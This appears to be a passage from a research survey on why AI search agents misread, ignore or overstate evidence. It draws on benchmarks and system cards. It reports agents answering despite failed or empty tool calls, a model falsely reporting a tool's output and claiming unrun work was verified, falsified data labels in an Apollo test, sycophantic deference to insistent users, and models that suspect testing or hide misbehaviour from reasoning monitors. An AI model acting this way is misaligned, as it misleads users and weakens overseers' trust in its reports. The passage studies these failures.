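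With such labels, a researcher can check whether an agent that answered wrongly had retrieved a gold document. The quality of the search tool made a large difference, with GPT-5 answering 55.9 percent of the questions correctly using a tool that matches words and 70.1 percent using one that compares meanings. The conference version of the paper (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adds a result of 59.9 percent with Google's search service.

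Chen and colleagues also removed the search and gave GPT-4.1 all the supporting documents for each question. It answered 93.49 percent correctly, compared with 35.42 percent when it had to search with the better tool, so finding the evidence was the larger problem for this model. But it still got 54 questions (6.51 percent) wrong, and annotators who reviewed them confirmed that the documents contained the answers.

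Newer models find more of the evidence, so misuse of it can account for a larger share of their remaining failures. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran six models with the same harness and search tool. Accuracy ranged from 38.0 percent for gpt-oss-120b to 74.1 percent for GLM 5.1. The researchers call a failure a retrieval gap if the agent retrieved no gold document and a utilization gap if it retrieved at least one. Utilization gaps made up 36 to 52 percent of failures, depending on the model. The share was highest for Kimi K2.6, and it rose to about 76 percent when counting only the questions that model answered wrongly, excluding those it left unanswered.

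These percentages include errors other than misreading. Search results showed only the first 512 tokens of a document, so an agent could retrieve a gold document without seeing the sentence it needed. It might also have found only one of several necessary documents. Liu and colleagues also estimate from text similarity that up to 20 percent of a model's wrong answers differed from the right one mainly in punctuation, capitals or extra words. This estimate is rough, because a date with one wrong digit is also very similar to the right one.

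Benchmark errors can also make a correct reading look like a misreading. In *FineVerify* (2026), two researchers examined suspicious cases in a 200-question subset of BrowseComp-Plus and confirmed ten errors. In each of the ten, the question, answer or evidence was inconsistent, or the question had more than one valid answer. An agent that finds the evidence but gives a valid answer other than the benchmark's counts as having misused the evidence.

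Liu and colleagues also describe a case in which an agent misread the question rather than a document, and the mistake determined how it read everything that followed. The question asked for the official bird of a state, with clues about the height of its capitol, its population growth, its governor's marriage and its border with a region of a neighbouring country. The answer was the mountain bluebird, the bird of Idaho, which borders Canada. GLM 5.1 took the border clue to mean that the state could be outside the United States. It settled on Uttarakhand in India, explained away the clues that didn't fit, and answered with the Himalayan monal. Kimi K2.6 checked one candidate state after another and found Idaho with almost the same number of searches, 37 against 38.

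*Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (Hsu, Yang and Lin, 2026) recorded in more detail what an agent does with its search results. The search tool stored up to 1,000 documents for each query and first showed the agent extracts from five. The agent could then browse further or open a document.

| Model | Gold documents in the stored results | Gold documents previewed | Gold documents opened or cited | Accuracy |
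|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.4% | 72.9% | 56.1% | 83.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.8% | 52.5% | 43.0% | 69.8% |

The table mainly shows how much evidence an agent can "retrieve" without reading it. The difference between the first and last columns is not the share of answers that GPT-5.5 misread, because many of the stored documents never entered its context and an agent may need only one of several gold documents for a question.

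### When the model already has an answer

Models often know, or think they know, the answer before they search. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested models on BrowseComp questions without any tools, and MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5 percent correctly at least once in four attempts. When the models could search, more than half of their queries started from information that had first appeared in their own reasoning rather than in a search result. Searching from a guess can still be useful, because the results may refute it. But after a model retrieved supporting evidence, that evidence appeared in its reasoning or answer within the next three rounds less than a third of the time. This measure probably misses some use, such as when a model returns to a document much later.

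The same researchers removed every supporting document from the BrowseComp-Plus collection, leaving only irrelevant and misleading ones. Six models averaged 6.2 percent when searching this collection and 26.1 percent with no tools. The misleading documents may have led the models away from correct guesses. Some of the drop could be desirable, since an agent that finds no support for a guess arguably shouldn't present it as an answer.

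In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) tested the conflict more directly. They first asked four open-weight models the BrowseComp-Plus questions without any documents and kept the questions each model got wrong. They then supplied passages that included the right answer, using the same passages for a given question in every condition. In some conditions, the model's own wrong answer also appeared earlier in the conversation, either as a confident statement by the assistant or as a claim by a user who was certain of it and asked for confirmation. The table gives the change in accuracy compared with having the passages and no earlier answer.

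| Model | Assistant had stated the wrong answer confidently | User insisted on the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | −16.1 points | −32.9 points |
| gpt-oss | −2.0 | −12.6 |
| Gemma | −1.1 | −2.4 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.0 | −3.5 |

Each model was tested on questions it had answered wrongly from memory. When the wrong answer did not appear in the conversation, three of the models answered more than 93 percent of these questions correctly from the passages, and Nemotron answered 73 percent. So the passages usually overrode what the models would otherwise have said, and a wrong answer reduced Nemotron's accuracy much more when it was written in the context.

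With the insistent user, Nemotron repeated the wrong answer in 49.1 percent of its responses. gpt-oss did so in 4.7 percent, and more often responded that it could not determine the answer, although the passages contained it. The experiment can't separate the effect of the user's confidence from that of the request to confirm, because both changed at once.

In a smaller test on about 25 questions per model, Pagadala and colleagues let Qwen3.5 and Nemotron search for themselves. When they put a gold document at the top of the first results, the agents still opened a decisive source in only 36 to 46 percent of runs. Putting the decisive passage directly into the context helped much more, raising accuracy over unaided search by 57.1 points for Qwen3.5 and 26.0 for Nemotron. Yet in 19 of 51 runs with the passage in context from the start, Nemotron kept searching until it reached its limit and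 then returned no answer. When it gave an answer in a readable form, it was right in 21 of 26 cases.

### Buttons that are not on the page

A model can also act on what it expects to find instead of the options it is given. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, tasks on live websites. At each step the model had to choose from a list of available actions, but 32.6 percent of its 2,071 actions were not on the list. When it had to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the car dealer CarMax's site, for instance, it tried to type into a search box that was not among its options, although it could have clicked a "Shop" link. It most often invented elements such as "Search", "Explore" or "Find", which are common on websites and suited its plan.

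To look for the cause inside the model, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to predict whether the next action would be an invented one. At the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, the probe reached an AUC of 0.80. Given one random case that led to an invented action and one that led to a valid action, it would give the first a higher score 80 percent of the time. The model may already be inclined towards an invented action before it starts writing, or the probe may be detecting pages on which the right action is hard to find.

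Shifting the activations along a direction taken from the probe corrected 85 percent of the invented actions and disrupted 7 percent of the valid ones. At these rates, the method would correct about 570 actions and disrupt about 100 across the whole dataset. But it lost much of its effect after a minor change to how the prompt listed the actions, so the direction partly depended on the prompt's format.

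Attempts to find the responsible parts of the network were less successful. The best adjustment to selected components corrected only 8.9 percent of the invented actions. The model also drew its information from more than one source. When the researchers scrambled the action list, the model could still choose the right element in about half of the previously valid steps, because it had used that element before and could copy it from its own history.

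## Answering when the tool returned too little, nothing or an error

An agent looking for the battery plant's opening date may find a page that gives only the year of the announcement, get no search results, or get an error when it fetches the page. In each case it has no basis for a date, so it should look elsewhere or abstain. Agents often give a date anyway, and sometimes they also misreport what they did to find it.

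### Related text that does not answer the question

The page that describes the plant as "announced in 2019" is related text of this kind. If the agent can still search, it should look for another source, such as a local news story about the opening. Otherwise it should abstain, though it can still report the year of the announcement.

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in simpler systems that retrieve text once and then answer. They call the retrieved context sufficient for a question if some answer is plausible given the information in it. An answer is plausible if it is the right kind of thing, such as a place for a question about a birthplace. The context must also contain everything needed for a definitive answer, so the plant page is insufficient.

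In one of the paper's examples, the question is which country Ali lives in. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. The context becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille. The definition doesn't require the answer A′ to be true, so a page with a wrong opening date for the plant would still be sufficient. The test can therefore be used while a system is running, when nobody has the correct answer to compare with.

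The team used Gemini 1.5 Pro to apply the definition automatically, and it agreed with human labels on 93 percent of 115 difficult examples. They then used it to sort questions from three datasets. In Musique, whose questions require combining two to four facts, 55.4 percent had insufficient context, although the dataset supplies its own source passages.

Adding retrieved text made the models abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1 percent of questions without retrieval and 52 percent with it. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100 to 18.6 percent, and GPT-4o's from 34.4 to 31.2 percent. Some of this drop is desirable, because the retrieved text often contained the answer. The questions with insufficient context are better evidence of a problem, because the models tended to answer them wrongly more often than they abstained. Claude abstained on more of these questions than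 Gemini and GPT-4o, but also answered fewer correctly.

The leading models still correctly answered 35 to 62 percent of the questions with insufficient context. Many of those answers probably came from training, but the models still got some questions right after the team removed the ones they could answer without retrieval. Some of the remaining questions had only two possible answers. In others, the text supplied one missing fact and the model supplied the rest. One question, for example, required the model to infer that the video game *Mickey's Safari in Letterland* belongs to the Mickey Mouse series.

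A system that abstained whenever the context was insufficient would therefore lose many correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's estimate of its confidence, and had the system abstain when the combined score fell below a threshold. This raised accuracy on the questions the system answered by 2 to 10 percent for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models. It made no difference for Gemma 27B on Musique, where the model was right only 18.4 percent of the time. Training models to answer "I don't know" was less reliable, and the models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

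When an agent answers from memory in a report with citations, the page it links to may not support the answer, even if the answer is correct. The agent could avoid this by saying that the answer comes from its own knowledge.

Later tests show some improvement in abstention, though they don't repeat this experiment. AbstentionBench contains questions that are underspecified, ill-posed or impossible to answer. OpenAI reports in GPT-5's system card that the model abstained in 53 percent of the AbstentionBench cases that called for it, compared with 44 percent for the earlier o3. DeepHalluBench also includes unanswerable questions, for deep research agents. Newer models don't always handle missing information better. GPT-5.4 asked for missing context in health conversations much less than GPT-5.2 did, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

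### Search and overconfidence

If an agent's confidence fell when its evidence was weak, users could at least discount its low-confidence answers. This requires calibration, which means that about 80 percent of the answers an agent gives with 80 percent confidence should be right. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examined whether using tools makes calibration worse, and whether the effect depends on the tool.

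They tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, in three settings. It first answered without tools, then with a tool and instructions for using it, and finally after reinforcement learning, in which it practised with the tool and was rewarded for good results. The tool was a search engine for general-knowledge questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and a Python interpreter for mathematics problems from the AIME competition and the MATH-500 collection.

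The team asked how confident the model was when it was wrong. If W is the set of questions that the model answered wrongly in all three settings, and p̂ᵢ is its stated confidence in its answer to question i, the measure is

mean confidence on incorrect predictions = (1/|W|) Σ p̂ᵢ, summed over the questions in W.

Using the same questions in every setting prevents a change in which questions the model gets wrong from affecting the comparison.

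| Questions | Tool | Confidence without the tool | With the tool | After training with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 87.9% | 90.1% | 94.8% |
| HotpotQA | Search | 85.9% | 91.1% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 96.8% | 91.5% | 86.8% |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 96.8% | 90.4% | 87.9% |
| MATH-500 | Code | 97.1% | 91.3% | 89.0% |

The model became more confident in its wrong answers with search, even though its accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 15.5 to 43.1 percent after training. It became less confident in its wrong answers with code. Both differences between using no tool and training with the tool were statistically significant.

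Xuan and colleagues suggest that the cause is the feedback each tool gives. A faulty program often produces an error message, which signals that something is wrong. A search usually returns results whether or not they answer the question. The model may then be more confident simply because it searched, and mistake a passage that repeats words from the question for evidence.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. The search questions asked for facts and the code questions asked for calculations, so we can't separate the effect of the tool from that of the task. The two kinds of agent were also trained with different methods. On the mathematics problems, the model started with about 97 percent confidence in its wrong answers, which left little room for an increase. A direct test would keep the questions fixed and change only the feedback, for example by hiding error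 messages from the code agent or warning the search agent when no result contained an answer.

Running code didn't make the model well calibrated either. The trained code agent had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.692 on AIME 2024, about the same as the trained search agent's 0.699 on HotpotQA. ECE is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size, so 0 is perfect.

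The search agent's scores also suggest that its confidence hardly varied with question difficulty. It was right 43.1 percent of the time on Natural Questions, with an ECE of 0.528, and 27.4 percent of the time on HotpotQA, with an ECE of 0.699. If the agent was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, or about 96 percent on Natural Questions and 97 percent on HotpotQA.

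To improve calibration, the team changed the reward used in training. Let c be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let q be the agent's stated confidence between 0 and 1. An existing method gives the reward

R = c − λ(q − c)².

The second term penalises confidence in wrong answers and doubt about right ones. But if λ = 1, a right answer with zero confidence earns 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a wrong answer with zero confidence. An agent that expects to fail can avoid any penalty by admitting it, and has little incentive to improve its answer. The team's new reward keeps the two outcomes apart:

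- A correct answer earns 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²), which is always at least 1.
- A wrong answer earns −β₂q², which is never more than 0.

The positive numbers β₁ and β₂ set how much the stated confidence q affects the reward. If they are equal, the expected reward for an agent with probability p of being right rises with q until q = p and then falls, so the agent does best by stating p. If they differ, it does best by overstating or understating its confidence.

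The table gives results for the 3-billion-parameter model with search. SimpleQA Verified is a set of factual questions that the team didn't use in training.

| Reward in training | Natural Questions: accuracy | ECE | SimpleQA Verified: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, without confidence | 43.1% | 0.528 | 34.8% | 0.610 |
| Existing method, λ = 1 | 22.3% | 0.091 | 21.2% | 0.027 |
| Existing method, λ = 1/3 | 44.5% | 0.307 | 35.8% | 0.203 |
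| New reward | 45.5% | 0.303 | 36.6% | 0.192 |

With λ = 1, the agent became well calibrated but about half as accurate on Natural Questions. The new reward reduced ECE by up to 68 percent without this loss, but simply lowering λ to 1/3 gave most of the same benefit for this model. An ECE of 0.3 is still large, since it means the agent's stated confidence was off by about 30 points on average. The team reports that the improvement carried over to a live search service and, in separate training, to mathematics with code. All the models had between 3 and 7 billion parameters and gave short answers, so the results may not apply to much larger agents that write long reports.

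### Empty results

A search with no results shows that a query found nothing in one search engine's index, which is only weak evidence that the thing doesn't exist. If a search for a plant's opening date returns nothing, the agent should try other words, such as the company's name or terms in the local language. If that fails too, it should report what it searched for and that it found no date. It shouldn't conclude that the plant never opened, or give the opening date of the company's other plant instead.

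An agent can draw too broad a conclusion from a search that finds nothing. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that an employee released a software change and asked Claude to watch for problems. Claude searched the logs for one type of error, found none, and reported "no error signal at all". An hour later it still considered the release healthy, although about 77,000 errors had accumulated under other names. The search had worked correctly, but it covered only one of the ways the release could fail. A web agent can make the same mistake if its query uses different words from the only relevant page.

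Agents also substitute a plausible alternative for an item they can't find. Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, read 900 traces of three open-weight models working with files, spreadsheets and databases, and found that this failure recurred. The agents also guessed how a database was organised instead of inspecting it. A query based on a wrong guess can return nothing even when the database contains the answer, so an agent may cause the empty result that it then misinterprets. The agents had web tools but none of the tasks required them, so the study doesn't show how often these failures occur in web research.

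OpenAI has tested a related case in which the missing material is an image. The company took questions about charts, removed the charts, and counted how often the model answered anyway. OpenAI reports that o3 did so 87 percent of the time and GPT-5 did so 9 percent of the time. The rate then rose to about 34 percent for GPT-5.1 and 54 percent for GPT-5.2, according to OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On questions with strict rules about the form of the answer, such as "Only output an integer", GPT-5.2's rate was 88.8 percent.

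OpenAI attributes part of the increase to these rules, because a model that may output only an integer can't explain that the chart is missing. Developers of research agents can create the same problem by requiring a year in every row of a table. Allowing "not found" as an entry would let the agent follow the format and still abstain. This would probably solve only part of the problem, since GPT-5.2 answered more than half of the questions even under lenient rules.

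### Failed and cancelled calls

A failed call should be easier to recognise than a poor search result, because the tool usually returns an error message. The agent can try again, use another source, or tell the user that it couldn't search. If it answers from memory, it should say that it has no current source. This matters most for questions about recent events, because the user may assume the agent has looked them up.

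If a user or the harness cancels a fetch before the page arrives, the agent has a record of the request but no information about the page. If part of the page has arrived, the agent can use it, but can't infer that the rest contains nothing relevant. OpenAI's published tests cover unavailable tools and error codes, but not cancelled calls.

OpenAI gave GPT-5 and o3 questions that required browsing, but the browsing tool didn't work. It classified 61 percent of o3's responses as deceptive, compared with 11 percent of GPT-5's. Because earlier models had tended to invent information when a tool was unreliable, OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on tasks where the tools were disabled or returned errors, and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't complete them. The test closely resembles this training, so it may overstate how well GPT-5 handles less obvious failures, such as when fetching a web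 page returns only its navigation menu.

Progress then slowed. In a test where every browsing call returned an error, 9.4 percent of GPT-5.1's responses and 9.1 percent of GPT-5.2's were deceptive, although the models only had to report that the tool had failed.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes another test, in which the task would normally require a search but the search tool is unavailable. A model fails if its final message doesn't acknowledge that the tool was missing. With both models at maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI ran the test without the standard instructions that discourage such behaviour in its products. The results aren't directly comparable with the earlier rates, because a model can fail to mention the missing tool without inventing a search.

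### Misreporting what the tool did

Sometimes a tool works and the agent misreports its output. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a pattern in which the model received an inaccurate or surprising result and told the user that the tool had returned the expected one. In one test, the tool returned 492 for a mathematics problem whose correct answer was 491, but Claude reported that the tool had returned 491.

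Claude's answer of 491 was right, but its statement about the tool was false. It should have given both numbers and noted that they disagreed. A user who saw only Claude's version would think that two independent calculations had produced 491 and would have no reason to check the faulty tool. An agent doing web research would make the same mistake if it remembered the correct opening date and attributed it to a page that gives a different one.

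Anthropic first suspected deception because an initial analysis had found internal features related to it. A feature is a pattern of activity inside the model that tends to appear with a particular idea. The researchers then built an attribution graph, which traces how features influence one another and the output, and found two competing processes. One used the tool result and promoted a number ending in 92. The other used an answer the model had computed while reading the question, before it called the tool, and promoted a number ending in 91, which the model gave as its answer.

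This suggests the false report began as a confusion between two sources. But features related to deception and mistakes became active just after the model had written 491. Another model, trained by Anthropic to describe internal activity in words, described the assistant as about to complete a deceptive response. When the researchers had Claude continue the conversation as the user, it wrote replies such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?". Anthropic concludes that the model recognised the discrepancy after writing the number and interpreted its own behaviour as misleading.

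The evidence for the cause is fairly direct, because the graph traces the computation that produced the number. The evidence for later recognition is weaker, because a deception feature may indicate that the text is false without indicating any wish to mislead, and the model that describes internal activity may be wrong. The graph covers a single episode, so other misreported results may have different causes.

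The card for Claude Mythos 5 gives a better idea of how common false reports are in ordinary work. Anthropic collected 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version of the model, mostly for research and engineering, and used Claude to find and group the problems. Three of the groups involve claims made without evidence.

| Problem | Uses affected, out of 886 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stating an unverified guess as fact | 41 (4.6%) | Claude reported that the software release was healthy after checking for one type of error. |
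| Reporting work as done or verified when it wasn't | 16 (1.8%) | Claude described a rebuilt workflow as "verified end-to-end" without running it. It failed as soon as the user ran it. |
| Inventing details that Claude never observed | 3 (0.3%) | Claude opened a session to test for a security fault and did nothing in it, but wrote that the fault existed. |

The counts are probably incomplete. Anthropic asked Claude to look for unambiguous problems and for mistakes that a competent employee wouldn't make, so it could have missed less obvious false claims. Claude may also miss the kinds of errors it tends to make itself. The tasks were mostly engineering, so the percentages are only a rough guide to web research, where users usually can't test a claim by running a program.

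Anthropic describes a separate set of typical sessions, including one in which Claude falsely claimed to have verified a code change. An engineer had asked Claude to translate a collection of safety-test prompts into six languages. Claude ran the translation successfully, then changed the code and described the finished change as "verified by tonight's run". That run had tested only the earlier version, and the user had to push Claude to run the final code. A research agent would make a similar mistake if it checked a paragraph against its sources, rewrote the paragraph, and still described it as checked.

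OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra has related but broader measures. On coding tasks chosen to provoke dishonesty, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra, for example by reporting actions or checks it hadn't carried out. OpenAI also had both models continue 54,218 real coding tasks from inside the company, with simulated tools. An automated monitor flagged low-severity misbehaviour in 13.62 percent of Astra's continuations and 19.46 percent of Sol's. Typical examples are overstated confidence and false claims of success, but the figures also include other kinds of misbehaviour, so the share of continuations with false reports is smaller.

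### Error and deception

OpenAI's deception rates include false reports made by mistake as well as attempts to mislead, because the company defines deception as a response that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. An agent that lost track of which version it had tested and named the wrong one would meet this definition without intending to mislead anyone.

The trace can show that an agent's report is false, such as when the agent wrote that its search had confirmed a date but the tool had returned an error. It can't show whether the agent overlooked the error or concealed it, but the model's written reasoning sometimes can. For example, the model may note that the search failed and then decide to give a date as though the search had succeeded.

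OpenAI uses a monitor that reads a model's reasoning to detect deception. In conversations representative of real use, it flagged about 4.8 percent of o3's responses and 2.1 percent of GPT-5's. In a later comparison, the rates were 7.7 percent for GPT-5.1 and 1.6 percent for GPT-5.2. The flagged behaviour includes lying about what tools returned, but also inventing citations and sounding more certain than the reasoning justified. On a set of conversations with known labels, 81 percent of the monitor's flags were correct, and it found 84 percent of the deceptive cases. Some of the flagged behaviour was harmless. GPT-5 left out citations that its instructions required more often than o3 did, but in many of these cases it had no relevant source to cite.

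Changing an agent's reasons to give a false report provides stronger evidence of intent. The GPT-6 Astra card includes a test of this kind by Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI systems. In a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs, and Astra in 17 of 10,000. When the instructions explained that inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare, Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 runs, compared with about 34 expected at its original rate. Ordinary labelling mistakes would be less likely to disappear this way, although the explanation may also have made the model more careful. When asked follow-up questions, the model sometimes repeated the false claims to a person or withheld a correction.

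Apollo warns that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests are not strong evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, because Astra often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test. OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning revealed about theirs. So although Astra gives fewer false reports in these tests, it may be harder to tell whether the remaining ones are mistakes or deception.

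## Building one inference on another over many steps

After misreading one page, an agent may run twenty more searches that all assume the misreading is true. Each step can look reasonable given the one before, even though the conclusion goes far beyond anything the agent read.

| Step | What the agent retrieves | What it writes | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "The company plans to hire up to 600 people at the plant by 2025." | "The plant has 600 employees." | The agent dropped "plans" and "up to". |
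| 2 | A story about exports to Japan from the company's other plant, which the story calls "the company's factory" | "The plant has 600 employees and exports to Japan." | It merged two plants. |
| 3 | Nothing new | A search for "battery plant 600 jobs Japanese carmaker contract" | It guessed that a contract had led to the hiring, and searched for the guess. |
| 4 | Three articles that repeat the hiring plan, and one about talks with a Japanese carmaker | "Several sources confirm that a Japanese contract created 600 jobs." | It took pages that matched its own guess as confirmation. |

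The last search was a poor check because its query mentioned 600 jobs and Japanese carmakers, so the search engine returned pages about them. The three articles are also based on the same company announcement, so they count as one source. A neutral query such as "battery plant number of employees 2024" might have found the page with the figure of 450.

### When a guess steers the search

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested how a wrong guess affects a search. They wrote small collections of documents about invented people and events, so that models couldn't answer from memory, and gave ten models a keyword search tool. In one experiment with 200 questions, they compared a plain question with the same question followed by a wrong suggestion, in which the user named a person, said they weren't sure, and asked the agent to check.

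The table shows how far three rates fell, in percentage points, when the user made the wrong suggestion.

| Model | Correct answers | Runs whose searches returned evidence for the right answer | Runs in which the agent opened such evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
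| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The two GPT models mostly failed to find the contrary evidence. Qwen3-Next usually found it but often didn't open it, and the last three models mostly opened it but still gave wrong answers more often. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss of accuracy.

Luna's queries often repeated the suggested name, and the keyword tool then returned documents containing it. Luna may have favoured the user's answer, or it may have copied a name from the question. The effects were smaller and less consistent when the models wrote down their own first guess before searching. Deference to the user may therefore explain part of the loss, as it may in Pagadala and colleagues' test with an insistent user.

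A record of failed work can also keep an agent on the wrong line of inquiry. Xiao and Yu placed ten fruitless searches in agents' histories and measured how often the agents then switched to a more productive line. Qwen3-Next switched in every run without a history, in 87 percent of runs with an equally long history of irrelevant searches, and in 23.5 percent of runs with the fruitless searches. Seven other models switched 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points less often after the fruitless searches than after the irrelevant ones.

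In a third experiment, the first page of results included one document supporting the right answer and one supporting a wrong answer. Putting the document with the wrong answer first made nine models choose that answer more often, by 7.6 to 66 points. When the researchers supplied all the evidence in full, the order made a detectable difference to only one model. The agents could make only three tool calls, and the documents in these experiments were typically under 20 words long, so the effects may be larger or smaller on the web.

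*Lost in the Maze* (2025) tests search traces for confirmation bias with an LLM judge, which flags a run if the agent spends half or more of its tool calls on the same incorrect answer. The judge needs the correct answer, so the test works on benchmarks but not for a user who doesn't know the answer.

### How errors add up

If each step is sound with probability p, and the steps are independent, then all t steps are sound with probability pᵗ. For ten steps with p = 0.95, this is 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60, so about 40 percent of runs contain at least one unsound step. For twenty steps, about 64 percent do.

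Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to ask how long a task can be before the chance of a flawless run falls to s:

H = ln s / ln p.

If each step independently has a 95% chance of being correct, the chance that every step is correct drops below half at the fourteenth step. At 99%, it drops below half at the sixty-ninth. A small gain in accuracy per step can therefore make much longer tasks feasible.

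The formula assumes that every step has the same independent chance of being sound and that the agent never corrects a mistake. Neither assumption holds when an agent does research. The steps of a run share a topic, so they tend to be easy or hard together. Suppose half of all questions are easy, with every step sound, and half are hard, with each step sound 90 percent of the time. The average is still 0.95, but the share of flawless ten-step runs is (1 + 0.9¹⁰)/2, or about 67 percent, compared with the 60 percent the formula gives. On the hard questions, the share is about 35 percent.

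An earlier error can also make the next one more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong. They scored each new addition separately, so an inherited wrong total did not count as a new mistake. At turn 100, accuracy was below its starting level even with a fully correct history, so length alone reduced accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reason before they answer were largely unaffected.

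The difficulty of the task matters too. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a counter that only had to go up by one each time still worked where the running total failed. Models can also fail on problems they would otherwise solve. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compared models' accuracy on spatial problems with and without an earlier wrong answer in the conversation. For GPT-4.1, accuracy on a problem without the wrong answer barely predicted accuracy with it (correlation 0.13). For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the correlation was 0.73.

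Reasoning may help less in research than in arithmetic. A model can redo a sum, but if its context contains only its own note that the plant has 600 employees, it has to fetch a page again to discover that the number is 450. Citation accuracy also falls as the number of tool calls grows.

Correcting unsound steps improves the odds considerably. If an agent corrects a share r of them before they do harm, each step ends up sound with probability 1 − (1 − p)(1 − r). With p = 0.95 and r = 0.5, this is 0.975, and ten steps all end up sound about 78 percent of the time. Some unsound steps also never affect the answer, because the agent abandons the line of research they belong to.

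### Examining every step of a research run

In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues examined these errors in six deep research agents. Their benchmark, DeepHalluBench, has 100 queries, half calling for a report and half for a short answer. They took 75 from existing collections and made 25 unanswerable ones by changing a detail in an answerable query. In one, for example, they changed a footballer's star sign from Taurus to Scorpio so that no real player fitted the description. They spent about 30 minutes checking each unanswerable query by hand.

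The researchers chose the 75 existing queries because agents made errors on them. In the paper's first version, they ran the candidates through Gemini's deep research agent and kept those with the worst scores. The current version uses two open-source agents, gpt-researcher and MiroThinker, instead. In both versions, the error rates apply to difficult queries rather than ordinary use.

The current version's classification of errors, PING, replaces an earlier one called PIES. PING covers four types of error, each with a score between 0 and 1.

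| Error | Score |
|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | (fabricated claims + misattributed claims) / all claims |
| Ignored evidence | total penalty for ignored evidence / estimated worst possible penalty |
| Faulty actions | (irrelevant actions + repeated actions + actions based on an earlier fabrication) / all planned actions |
| Neglected requirements | parts of the query that no action addressed / all parts of the query |

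For ignored evidence, the researchers group retrieved passages on the same point into clusters and rank the clusters by relevance. An ignored cluster with S passages and rank R adds a penalty of

S × N / R,

where N is the number of lower-ranked clusters that the agent used. If an agent ignores a second-ranked cluster of three passages and uses four less relevant clusters, the penalty is 3 × 4 / 2 = 6. In the worst case, the agent ignores the most relevant clusters and uses only the least relevant. The overall score is the mean of the four.

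Five of the agents are commercial products, and the researchers rebuilt their traces from the text on the products' web pages, so anything the companies don't display is missing. Software and language models sorted this text into plans, searches and summaries. Two annotators checked 20 rebuilt and scored traces by hand, and the team revised its prompts after each of three rounds. The share of items with a discrepancy fell from 71 percent to about 4 percent. The final figure may be too low if the revised prompts had become fitted to those traces.

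The first version gives these scores, where lower is better.

| Agent | Unsupported claims | Ignored evidence | Faulty actions | Neglected requirements | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.231 | 0.237 | 0.020 | 0.107 | 0.149 |
| OpenAI | 0.221 | 0.312 | 0.046 | 0.040 | 0.155 |
| Gemini | 0.217 | 0.279 | 0.017 | 0.187 | 0.175 |
| Salesforce (open source) | 0.323 | 0.100 | 0.029 | 0.288 | 0.185 |
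| Perplexity | 0.222 | 0.394 | 0.031 | 0.187 | 0.208 |
| Grok | 0.274 | 0.482 | not shown | not shown | |

More than one in five of each agent's claims were unsupported. OpenAI's and Grok's unsupported claims were mostly fabrications, which made up about 15 percent of all their claims. Salesforce's were mostly misattributions, which made up over 20 percent of its claims. Grok has no planning scores because its website doesn't show the intermediate steps. The ranking depends on giving the four scores equal weight. Salesforce had the highest rate of unsupported claims but ranked above Perplexity because it ignored so little evidence. It may have ignored less because it retrieved a narrower set of pages.

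For the short-answer queries, the first version reports each agent's accuracy and how often the agent said there was no answer. Subtraction gives the number of times each agent abstained on answerable queries.

| Agent | Right answers to 25 answerable queries | Abstentions on the same 25 | Abstentions on 25 unanswerable queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Grok | 6 | 3 | 2 |
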